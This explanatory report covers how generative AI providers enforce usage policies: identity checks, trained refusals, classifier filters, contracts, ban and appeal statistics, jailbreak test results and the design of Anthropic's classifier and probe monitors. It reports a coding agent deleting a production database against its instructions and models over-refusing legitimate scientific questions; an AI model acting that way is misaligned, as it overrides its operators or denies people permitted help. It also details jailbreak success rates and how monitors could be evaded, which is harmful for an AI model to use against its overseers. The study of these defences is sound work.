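# Usage Policies and Enforceable Controls: What Prevents the Misuse of Generative AI

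## What separates a usage policy from an enforceable control?

Generative AI models turn an instruction, called a prompt, into text, images, audio, video or computer code. Providers are the companies that develop these models or offer access to them. Most large providers publish a usage policy, often called an acceptable use policy, that sets out what their models may not be used for. A typical policy forbids pornography, scams, harassment, impersonation and malware, along with anything illegal.

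A usage policy cannot by itself stop someone who ignores it. An enforceable control blocks, detects or penalises a forbidden use without relying on the user's goodwill. For example, software may reject the prompt, an employee may close the account, or a court may award damages. Providers have four main kinds of control: identity checks on customers, refusals trained into the model, separate classifier filters, and contract terms. A provider can publish a long policy and do very little to enforce it. Klyman (2024) points out in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that publishing a policy costs a firm nothing if it does not invest in enforcement, and that some policies may be little more than public relations.

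### The path of one request

Suppose a man wants a sexual image of a colleague and opens an account with a commercial image generator. The provider's first chance to stop him is at sign-up. A service may ask only for an email address and a click on "I agree", which forms a contract that binds him to the usage policy. The click may also carry a self-attestation, which is an unverified statement that, for example, he is an adult or has permission to use the photographs he uploads. In a know-your-customer check (KYC, a term from banking), the provider verifies who the customer is, for example against an identity document, and sometimes why the customer wants access. A man who has to give his real name may drop the plan, and if he goes ahead, the provider knows whom to pursue.

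He then types a prompt and uploads a photograph. A classifier filter, a separate model that scores inputs or outputs, may check both before they reach the generator. If the score crosses the provider's threshold, the service returns an error and generates nothing. If the prompt clears the filter, the model may still give a refusal, a trained response in which it declines the request. Providers train refusals partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. A chat model placed in front of an image generator can decline to pass the request on. If the image is generated, a second classifier may check it and withhold it.

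Review can continue after the man has his picture. Google Cloud, which rents out Google's models and those of other companies, says in its documentation that automated classifiers look for suspicious activity. If they find any, Google may log the customer's prompts and store them for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read the flagged prompts and ask the customer to explain. A customer who fails to fix the problem, or whose abuse is severe or repeated, can lose access. Reports from other people also provide leads. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes user reports as a second pillar beside the company's own detection systems.

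This review covers customers who accept Google Cloud's standard online terms, while those with a negotiated master agreement are by default exempt from the prompt logging. Stricter rules apply to the models that Google Cloud designates "Advanced AI", which include Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra. Google logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days unless the model's provider has approved an exemption, and an organisation can't switch on such a model until a user with the right permission has accepted a safety addendum on behalf of the whole organisation.

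Often the man would use an app from a deployer, a business that builds its own product on a provider's model, and never deal with the provider himself. The provider's customer is then the deployer, so the provider depends on a flow-down clause, a contract term that obliges the deployer to impose the provider's rules on its own users. The clause gives the provider the right to cut someone off or sue afterwards, but no contract term can stop the model from generating a picture.

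Some rules are not checked at any of these points, and for some it is hard to see how they could be. Klyman quotes a rule from AI21 Labs, an Israeli provider, against automatically posting its model's text on any public site where more than 100 people may see it. Neither the prompt nor the output shows whether the text will be posted this way, so the provider would have to monitor other websites or wait for a complaint.

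### Deterministic and probabilistic enforcement

Controls also differ in how reliably they work. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) places them on a scale from hard to soft. Hard enforcement is deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same result, and it often comes with a guarantee. For example, a database rejects every user who lacks the right permission. Soft enforcement is probabilistic because it relies on a machine-learning model, whose output may almost always be correct but is not guaranteed to be correct in any particular case.

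The kind of control that is possible depends on the rule. Software can enforce a list of forbidden words by comparing strings. No such list defines hateful speech, so a provider that wants to prevent it has to train a classifier on examples and accept some errors. Most rules about images of real people have the same problem. Sexual content is a matter of degree, a system that does not recognise a face can only guess whether it belongs to a real person, and the picture does not show whether that person consented.

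Baracaldo's main complaint is that developers take precise rules and, for convenience, write them into the model's instructions in plain English and hope that the model complies. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. In one incident that the paper recounts, an AI coding agent deleted a company's production database although its instructions told it to change nothing. An ordinary access permission would have prevented the deletion. A deliberate attack called FragFuse defeated the prompt-based access rules of all four agents it was tested on, and then three systems built specifically to guard agents, each of which relied at least partly on language models.

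Deterministic controls are not necessarily better than probabilistic ones. A sign-up form that requires a ticked box is deterministic, but it stops no one who is willing to lie. A word list catches every word on it but misses all others. The July edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives figures for both kinds of control used against child abuse material. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material. Hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known abuse images, produced 12,614 of them. A classifier that looks for images not yet on any list produced another 2,018, which hash matching would have missed.

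Refusals and classifier filters are entirely probabilistic. An identity check is mixed, because the gate that keeps unverified customers out is deterministic but the judgement that a document is genuine can be wrong. A ban is also mixed, because it reliably shuts the account but depends on a classifier's or reviewer's verdict, which can be wrong. Baracaldo recommends stacking several layers so that a request that gets past one will meet another. Even a model with excellent refusal training counts as only one layer, and Baracaldo warns against using the same model to guard itself. That matters because two filters that each miss one forbidden request in ten will together miss one in a hundred only if their failures are independent, and if both have the same blind spot, the second adds almost nothing.

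### Bypass rates and false positives

Two numbers are needed to describe a probabilistic control. One is the bypass rate, the share of forbidden requests that succeed despite the control under stated test conditions. If 30 of 1,000 forbidden requests get through, the bypass rate is 3 percent. The conditions matter as much as the rate because a real abuser can try again. If each attempt has a 3 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78 percent. A control that looks strong against single requests can therefore be weak against a persistent abuser, unless the provider limits the number of attempts or closes the account after the first few.

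The other number is the false positive rate, the share of permitted requests that the control wrongly blocks. When forbidden requests are rare, even a low rate can mean that most blocked requests were permitted. For example, if a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them forbidden, a filter that catches 97 of the 100 and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest will block about 10,000 permitted requests. Roughly 99 of every 100 requests it blocks will therefore be permitted ones. The provider can raise the threshold to block fewer of them, but the filter will then let more abuse through. Any claim about a filter that gives only one of the two numbers leaves out what the provider gave up to achieve it.

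### What providers forbid on paper

The most detailed study of the written rules is now more than two years old. For a 2024 paper, Stanford researcher Kevin Klyman collected the policies that 30 developers had in place that April and recorded every distinct use they prohibited, 127 in all. Anthropic's policy listed 69 of these, the most of any, while the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi listed 6.

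All 30 developers banned illegal content in general terms, but their specific bans varied. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, child sexual abuse material and other harm to children in 21, and weapons in 7. Because more policies named misinformation than child abuse, Klyman suggests that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. The general ban on illegal content weakens this inference somewhat, since it covers child abuse material whether or not a policy names it. Some developers banned broad categories of sexual content, while Meta and Mistral named only prostitution and sexual violence. ElevenLabs, the one audio company in the sample, banned tricking people into giving up account details such as passwords, which Klyman connects with voice-cloning scams.

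The number of uses a policy prohibited was a poor guide to how much the developer enforced it. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, prohibited 24.5 uses on average, against 20 for developers who kept their models on their own servers. Yet open-weight developers usually cannot see what users do. One of Klyman's explanations is that developers have less to lose by prohibiting a use when nobody expects them to act on the prohibition.

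Scholars disagree about how binding acceptable use policies are. Klyman treats them as legally binding, because developers write them into their terms of service or model licences. Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Private ordering, generative AI and the 'platformisation paradigm'*, group them with vaguer, more PR-friendly documents that are less enforceable than terms and conditions. The terms they studied, from 13 services in early 2023, contained plenty of firm language, most of it favouring the provider. Every service made the user liable for copyright infringement in the output. Midjourney warned users who knowingly infringed and cost it money that "we're going to come find you and collect that money from you". Some of these clauses may be invalid in consumer contracts in many countries, but a user would need the means to challenge them.

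### The case for policies, and what strict enforcement costs

A policy is useful even where enforcement is weak. It gives the provider grounds to limit an account, close it or sue its owner, and it may later serve as evidence in court. It can also guide how developers train a model. The risks that Meta listed as targets for Llama 2's refusal training matched the prohibitions in the model's licence, and OpenAI removed some content that violated its policies from GPT-4's training data. But policies matter most for people who mean no harm. In a post that preceded the paper *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman argues that most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow a clear rule despite gaps in enforcement. Companies have the stronger reason to comply, since their lawyers worry about breach of contract. A policy is unlikely to deter an individual who wants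 to hurt someone, and Klyman does not expect policies to change the average individual user's behaviour much either.

Stricter enforcement may suppress the outside tests that would reveal whether a control works. Researchers who look for weaknesses in a model have to send it forbidden requests, so they look like abusers to an automated system. Klyman cites work by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, who examined seven major developers with acceptable use policies and found that none had a comprehensive exemption for researchers. Honest researchers may lose their accounts, and some will avoid the work for that reason. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies for protection.

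Usage policies can also hinder other legitimate uses. The Llama 2 licence forbade uses involving the operation of heavy machinery that risk injury, which on a plain reading could cover a robotics laboratory. Rules against drug-related content can hinder services that help addicts use drugs more safely. Close enforcement also requires the provider to read what people type, or have software read it, which puts private conversations at risk if data protection is poor. Klyman also objects, more basically, that policies put responsibility on users who sometimes cannot bear it. A rule against self-harm content makes sense for someone who spreads such material, but much less for a person in crisis who turns to a chatbot for help.

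### Who discloses how they enforce

Outsiders can judge enforcement only if providers describe it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scorecard that Stanford researchers began in 2023, tracks whether they do. All 10 companies in the first edition published their prohibited uses, but Klyman reports that only 3 disclosed how they enforced them and only 2 gave users any justification when enforcing them. For the second edition, in May 2024, the researchers asked companies to submit their own reports, and 10 of 14 gave at least some high-level details of their enforcement. Google stated in that round that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

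The improvement did not last for every company. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Part of the drop reflects a different set of companies and a harder test, in which 55 of the indicators were new. But 7 of the 9 companies that appeared in both years also scored lower, and some disclosures shrank. In 2024, OpenAI pointed to a description of its human reviewers, its automated classifiers, and the steps from warning to suspension to ban. The corresponding document for its o3 model contained little beyond a remark that the model can refuse to call the image generator.

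Five of the 100 indicators concern usage policies: who may use the model, which uses are forbidden, how the company enforces the policy, how often it does so, and how the rules vary by region. All 13 companies earned the first two points, including xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, which tied for last place overall. Anthropic earned all five. Meta earned only the first two, which means that it did not disclose its method of enforcement or any enforcement statistics to the index's standard. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of how well the protections they add in training work, and none published enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

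A second review, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), covers the following year and also looks at 13 providers. It found that the leading companies had made moderate progress since 2025 in reporting incidents and policy violations, and that the rest had made limited progress. Providers report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other kinds of misuse "remains unknown".

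### What ban counts leave out

Anthropic publishes more enforcement figures than most companies, but a count of bans settles little by itself. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports that the company banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 bans in the first half of 2025. The January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million for the second half of 2025. The number then rose almost eightfold, to 11.4 million, in the first half of 2026.

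Bans may have risen because abuse grew, detection improved or the service had more users. One person can also open thousands of accounts with a script, so a single campaign against fake registrations could account for much of the rise. Not all the bans concern misuse in the ordinary sense. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations of the usage policy, breaches of the terms of service and sign-up from an unsupported country as grounds for a ban. The 2025 editions of the transparency page mentioned only the usage policy as a ground for action; the 2026 editions add the company's terms and its rules on supported regions. Without a breakdown by reason, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many of the 11.4 million banned accounts involved fraud, weapons or sexual images.

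Appeals give some indication of how many bans were mistakes. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11 percent of the number appealed. In the second half of 2024, it reversed 1,500 bans from 36,000 appeals, or about 4 percent. If a reversal means that the ban was wrong, 42,000 is the minimum number of wrongful bans, because most people whose accounts were closed never appealed. Some of them had no case, and others may have opened a new account or gone to a competitor.

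Ban counts leave out the violations that nobody detected. Ignoring wrongful bans, 11.4 million bans would imply about 12.7 million violating accounts if Anthropic's systems catch nine in ten, and 114 million if they catch one in ten. If a provider's detection got worse, it would report fewer bans, and its users might appear to be behaving better. A provider could narrow the range by having people check a random sample of conversations for missed violations, though the sample would have to be very large for rare abuses. An outside tester can send a known number of forbidden requests and measure what share get blocked, but these invented requests may be easier or harder to stop than those of real abusers.

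## How often do a model's own refusals hold?

Refusals are the easiest control to test from outside, because a tester needs little more than an account and a list of forbidden requests. The results depend heavily on how the tester asks. A model may refuse every plain request on the list but answer almost all of them when the tester uses a jailbreak, an input written to get around the model's training. A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that gets a model to answer most forbidden requests in a domain.

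### How training produces a refusal

A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In doing so, it learns a lot of chemistry and how people write scams, but it doesn't learn to withhold any of it. Developers can try to filter dangerous material out of the text first. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the research, that nobody can be sure of catching every instance in datasets this large. Some of the material is also valuable, since the coding ability that can help people attack software also helps them build it.

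Most of the work therefore comes afterwards. Developers show the model sample requests paired with the answers they want. For a forbidden request, the answer is a refusal or a harmless partial answer. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make such answers more likely. Preference training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, then shifts the model towards answers that raters favour. Raters can be inconsistent or systematically wrong, and the model learns their mistakes too.

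Some newer models also reason about a written policy before they answer. OpenAI trains its models to produce a long chain of thought, where they can work out whether a request falls under the company's guidelines, and it says this reasoning makes them better at resisting attempts to bypass safety rules. OpenAI drew GPT-6 Astra's biology training examples from both real conversations and invented ones based on threat scenarios, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

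Developers then attack their own models and train them to refuse the attacks that worked, a technique called adversarial training. OpenAI has automated much of this with an attacker model, GPT-Red. Searching for weaknesses takes a lot of computing power. One part of OpenAI's automated jailbreak testing of Astra used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip, excluding the computing power used by the attacker models.

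Training gives a model only a tendency to refuse. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training makes the words of a refusal very probable after requests that resemble the training examples. No part of the model looks the request up in the policy. If a request resembles none of the examples, the model may answer it, because it still has the knowledge it learned to withhold. Most services also choose words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Reasoning about the policy helps, but the model also learned to interpret the policy from examples and can misread it. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks will likely exist for any deep learning model.

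### What repeated attempts do to a low bypass rate

If each attempt independently has a chance p of getting past a refusal, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The earlier calculation used this formula for 50 attempts at 3 percent each. For ten attempts at 6.7 percent each, the chance is 1 − 0.933¹⁰, or about 50 percent.

Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten tries. They give only the ten-try figure, so the per-try rate of 6.7 percent assumes that the tries are independent. Their data come from AI developers' own reports on major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The data concern prompt injection, which often means planting instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often a user can get a chatbot to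 drop a refusal.

By this formula, a provider would have to cut the single-try rate from 6.7 percent to about 0.1 percent to bring the ten-try figure down from 50 percent to 1 percent. Even then, someone who could make a thousand attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts on that scale are realistic. According to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report in The Star, testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sent one system thousands of automated prompts before it gave them the recipe for a lethal mixture it had at first refused to provide.

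Real attempts are seldom independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the chance of success. Suppose half of all forbidden requests never succeed and the other half succeed 13.4 percent of the time. The average is still 6.7 percent, but the chance of success within ten tries, averaged over all requests, falls to about 38 percent. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, will do better than the formula predicts. Measuring repeated attempts directly is safer. OpenAI does this in one of its tests, where automated attackers adapt during the conversation and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attacks.

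Newer figures for prompt injection are much lower. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, ran 1,810 selected attacks on Astra with its safeguards on and estimated an 8.5 percent chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 27.0 percent. If each attempt succeeds independently, these correspond to about 0.6 and 2.1 percent per attempt. The difference between Astra and Sol is a clean measure of progress because both faced the same attacks, but the 2025 figure of one half came from different attacks and can't be compared as directly.

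### How long the UK institute's experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by the time its experts take to defeat them. Its red team, a group that poses as attackers, works with the leading companies and looks for universal jailbreaks, which make a system comply with a high share of the requests it was trained to refuse. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported finding one for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden information almost as accurately as similarly capable models with no safeguards.

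The institute measured how long an expert needed to get two leading systems, released six months apart, to comply with requests about biological misuse. The earlier system took 10 minutes to break, with a weakness that was already public. The later one took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times the effort, and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. It also cautions that a compliant answer is not necessarily dangerous, because the test did not check whether the information was correct or whether a novice could use it.

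Refusals alone don't explain the improvement. The institute links it to companies' use of more safety training, real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and faster repair of universal jailbreaks, but it did not measure how much each contributed. Two systems are also weak evidence for a trend. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, called attack time "a pretty rough metric" when presenting the results in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025).

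Davies gave another comparison that better isolates refusals. His team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Companies often build extra monitoring for a single category, so the 10 minutes is probably a better estimate of how long the model's general refusal training holds against an expert. The team didn't need a jailbreak for some malicious requests, because the systems answered them anyway.

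The institute suggests that biology may be easier to defend partly because fewer harmless requests resemble the dangerous ones. If so, rules about images of real people are probably harder to enforce through refusals. Most people who upload a photograph and ask for a change want nothing forbidden, and a model that refused them all would be useless for editing photographs.

The latest models from different companies also differed, with some taking Davies's team about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. More capable models were not reliably more resistant to attack. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks in a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies noted a slight upward trend, but it was tiny compared with the 40-fold difference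 between the two systems, and he attributed the large gains to deliberate investment by companies. The competition tested AI agents, so the link between capability and resistance could be stronger or weaker for ordinary chat.

Results from 2026 give no reason to think the problem has gone away. In February, the UK AI Security Institute published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star reported that Davies's team had obtained hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The earlier test took 7 hours, but it concerned biology rather than computer security, so the shorter time doesn't mean that safeguards had weakened.

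### Refusals without the other safeguards

OpenAI has tested how well its models refuse jailbreaks with the filters and monitors switched off. The company used attacker models to write a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and computer security. The table shows the share of these prompts that each of three models refused. GPT-6 Luna is the fastest and most economical model in the GPT-6 family.

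| Jailbreak prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 89.3% |
| Computer security | 59.0% | 91.5% | 87.5% |

Astra's results are a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's, though the test exaggerates the gap. OpenAI told the attacker models to write prompts that would defeat earlier GPT models, so Sol was bound to do badly. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had also produced training data for Astra, but the rest came from one that had not, which makes it harder to argue that Astra merely memorised the attacks.

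Even low bypass rates leave room for a persistent abuser. Astra's bypass rate for computer security was 8.5 percent per prompt, which would mean about a 59 percent chance of at least one bypass in ten independent tries. Price also matters. On high-risk biology prompts, Luna's bypass rate was 26.2 percent, nearly ten times Astra's 2.7 percent, though the same usage policy may cover both models.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results also show that a model's refusals may reveal little about the product people use. On its own, the model refused only about 6 percent of the high-risk biology jailbreaks. With its other safeguards running, it held up in the July 2026 tests that FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The attacks were different, so the results are not directly comparable, but much of the protection very likely came from the filters around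 the model.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, comes closest to a public test of refusals without other controls. For *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested the model's built-in safeguards with requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They sent the requests through DeepSeek's own online service, so if the company had a separate filter in front of the model, it did not stop them.

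The model refused every harmful request when the testers asked plainly, but it answered between 98 and 100 percent of them in every domain when they used jailbreaks. They tried three attacks. The one that took the least effort, about 15 minutes, succeeded every time. The other two took about 45 and 150 minutes, and each succeeded 99.6 percent of the time. The answers were detailed, and the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

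Someone had already posted the 15-minute attack on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro. DeepSeek had either not trained the new model against it or had tried and failed. Struppek and colleagues conclude that people with little skill could do the same. That seems fair for an attack that only needs copying, but the recorded times are those of professional testers, and a beginner might take longer with the other attacks.

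The repeated-attempts formula would miss this failure entirely. A tester who sent only plain requests would have measured a bypass rate of zero, and the formula would then predict that no number of attempts could succeed. Once a universal jailbreak exists, an abuser no longer has to rely on luck, and the time spent finding it is spread over every later use. Fifteen minutes of work spread over 100 forbidden answers is 9 seconds each. For the system that took the UK institute's experts over 7 hours to jailbreak, it is a little more than 4 minutes each, provided the company doesn't find and close the jailbreak first. A company can retrain or replace a model on its own servers, but it cannot repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

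### Refusing permitted requests

A provider could strengthen a model's refusals by training it to refuse anything that sounds dangerous, but the model would then also refuse a nurse asking about overdoses. Researchers call this kind of false positive over-refusal. Struppek and colleagues do not report an over-refusal rate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Astra responds more safely to dangerous biology requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refuses more harmless ones. In OpenAI's biology tests without the other safeguards, Astra responded safely to 99.8 percent of the most dangerous prompts, compared with 94.3 percent for Sol, and wrongly refused 2.2 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 1.1 percent for Sol. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found the same pattern with a different set of requests and a safeguarded version of the model. Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio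 thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2 percent for Sol, and 4.7 percent of harmless requests, compared with 1 percent for Sol.

OpenAI's 99.8 percent and SecureBio's 82.9 percent differ partly because the two used different questions and partly because they define failure differently. OpenAI counts answers that break its own policy, while SecureBio counts any substantive answer. SecureBio had noted when testing Sol that the model's answers varied in how risky they were, so some of Astra's answers to the remaining 17.1 percent of questions may have been fairly harmless.

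Much of the harm from refusals falls on scientists. One OpenAI test asks models why a laboratory procedure failed, using 156 questions that biologists wrote from procedures they had used themselves. Astra scored 48.4 percent. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 63.5 percent, which implies that Astra refused about 15 percent of the questions. Some of these refusals were intended, because OpenAI restricts some help with experiments that could serve either medicine or weapons, but they still leave a researcher without an answer.

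OpenAI had warned of some of this in *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model's release. It said its safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended, and might interrupt legitimate work with no obvious connection to computer security. OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it can switch on for accounts it considers high-risk. Most customers avoid the extra refusals, but a security researcher whose account OpenAI wrongly flags will face them.

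A model can get better at refusing harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. Across a broader set of sensitive topics, OpenAI found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and also refused fewer harmless ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 still responded harmlessly to forbidden requests at a high rate and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Claude Mythos 5.1 also rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive subjects, but Anthropic found that it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did.

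## What do separate classifier filters add, and at what cost?

A refusal depends on the same model that an attacker is trying to manipulate. A classifier filter adds a second model with a much narrower task, so the attacker has to get a forbidden answer out of the first model and past the second. GPT-5.6 Sol's results with and without its other safeguards suggest how much a filter can add. Filters also use extra computing power and block some requests that broke no rule. The best public evidence is on text filters meant to block help with weapons and cyberattacks. Image filters work on the same principle but have to detect different content.

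### How a written rule becomes a block

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how to build a filter that guards the company's Claude models. Developers first write a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the model may and may not help with. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude then uses the list to write a large number of sample prompts and answers in every category. The developers translate samples into other languages and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add harmless questions from a contractor so that the classifier learns not to block such requests.

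Each sample has a label, and training adjusts the classifier until it scores forbidden samples higher than permitted ones. When a new kind of attack appears, the developers can revise the constitution, generate new samples and retrain the classifier without changing Claude.

Developers usually set the threshold by deciding what share of harmless prompts they are willing to block, running a set of harmless prompts through the classifier, and picking the score exceeded by only that share. With 200 harmless prompts and a limit of 5 percent, ten will score above the threshold.

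The limit holds only if real users write prompts like the ones in the set. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) set detector thresholds to give a 5 percent false positive rate on 200 tidy instructions from a research dataset, then tested them on prompts from real users. One detector wrongly flagged between about 12 and 27 percent of the real prompts, depending on which of four chat models it was guarding. Resetting the thresholds on real prompts reduced the false positives, but the detectors, including some with excellent average scores, then missed many attacks of particular kinds. The four chat models were small and old, and a large provider can set its thresholds on its own traffic. But a false positive rate measured on a public test set may still be far from the rate a provider's customers experience.

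### Anthropic's 2025 filters

Anthropic began with a prototype and invited outsiders to break it. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions with a single method, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless questions and needed a lot of computing power, so the company built a lighter version.

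It tested the lighter version with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The filters cut the share that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, stopping about 19 of every 20 prompts that would otherwise have worked. The share of ordinary conversations that Claude refused rose by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 in a sample of 5,000), which was not statistically significant. Computing costs rose by 23.7 percent, a large expense for a company that serves millions of people.

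In February 2025, Anthropic opened a filtered model to the public for a week and challenged people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. No one got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. The company judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close.

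The participants had two advantages over a real abuser. They learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough to count, whereas someone making a weapon would have to try the recipe. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though in normal service it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and updated the filters in response. But a real abuser doesn't have to stop after seven days.

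### Scoring the question and answer together

The 2025 system used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer, and neither had access to the other's text. Some dangerous exchanges look harmless when each half is examined separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer in the context of the prompt. It scores the answer repeatedly as Claude writes it and can stop Claude partway through. This increased the computation used by the filters by 50%, because a larger model had to check every answer.

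To reduce the compute needed, the researchers split the work into two stages. A small classifier scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about a tenth, to a larger and more accurate classifier. The small one can have a high false-alarm rate because its alarms only trigger a second check. The two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but much of the saving came from ordinary engineering, since the updated larger classifier already used three times less.

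The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activations of the model it guards. Activations are the thousands of numbers Claude computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). The probe multiplies them by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. For one pair of Google models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token and a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

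The system smooths the probe's score over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word is unlikely to set off an alarm. If the smoothed score is high enough, a separate classifier also checks the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the whole system adds about 1 percent more computation.

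Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and a separate classifier had less overlap in their errors than two separate classifiers did, and that the mixed pair caught more jailbreaks. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, argued in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that relying on probes is dangerous because it ties a provider's defences to the same activations. An attack that distorts those activations might get past both the model's refusal training and the probe. Anthropic's final system also keeps a separate classifier, which checks only the exchanges that the probe has already marked as suspicious.

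### How much stronger the newer designs are

Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to attack each design and try to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They recorded a serious weakness if a single attack got answers to at least six of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Design | Serious weaknesses | Test queries | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
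|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost clearly fell, but the evidence that the newer designs are stronger is less certain because testers found so few serious weaknesses. If the exchange classifier had the same rate of serious weaknesses as the old design, testers would be expected to find about four, and they would find two or fewer about a fifth of the time by chance. The evidence is better for the three newer designs combined, which had 8 serious weaknesses in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the researchers changed the questions and rewards along the way and the filters guarded different Claude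 models.

The time attacks took gives a mixed picture. Four attacks on the old design got answers to all eight questions, and their inventors reported an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack did so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. No paid tester got all eight answers from the final system in about 1,736 hours of combined work, but the system's one serious weakness took 30 hours to find.

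The paid testers were also not the strongest attackers. None of them found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues admit in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In Anthropic's own later tests, reported in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), one automated attack got 92 to 100 percent of 25 harmful biology prompts past the deployed filter. Davies likewise reported that the UK institute had broken every system it tested. Filters seem to stop most people who try for a few days from finding a universal jailbreak, but not specialists with the right software.

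The drop in false alarms is also smaller than it first appears, at about a third. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent reported in 2025, but when they rebuilt the old design for their own comparison, it refused only 0.073 percent of real traffic. The final system also refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier did.

### Why most flags can be wrong

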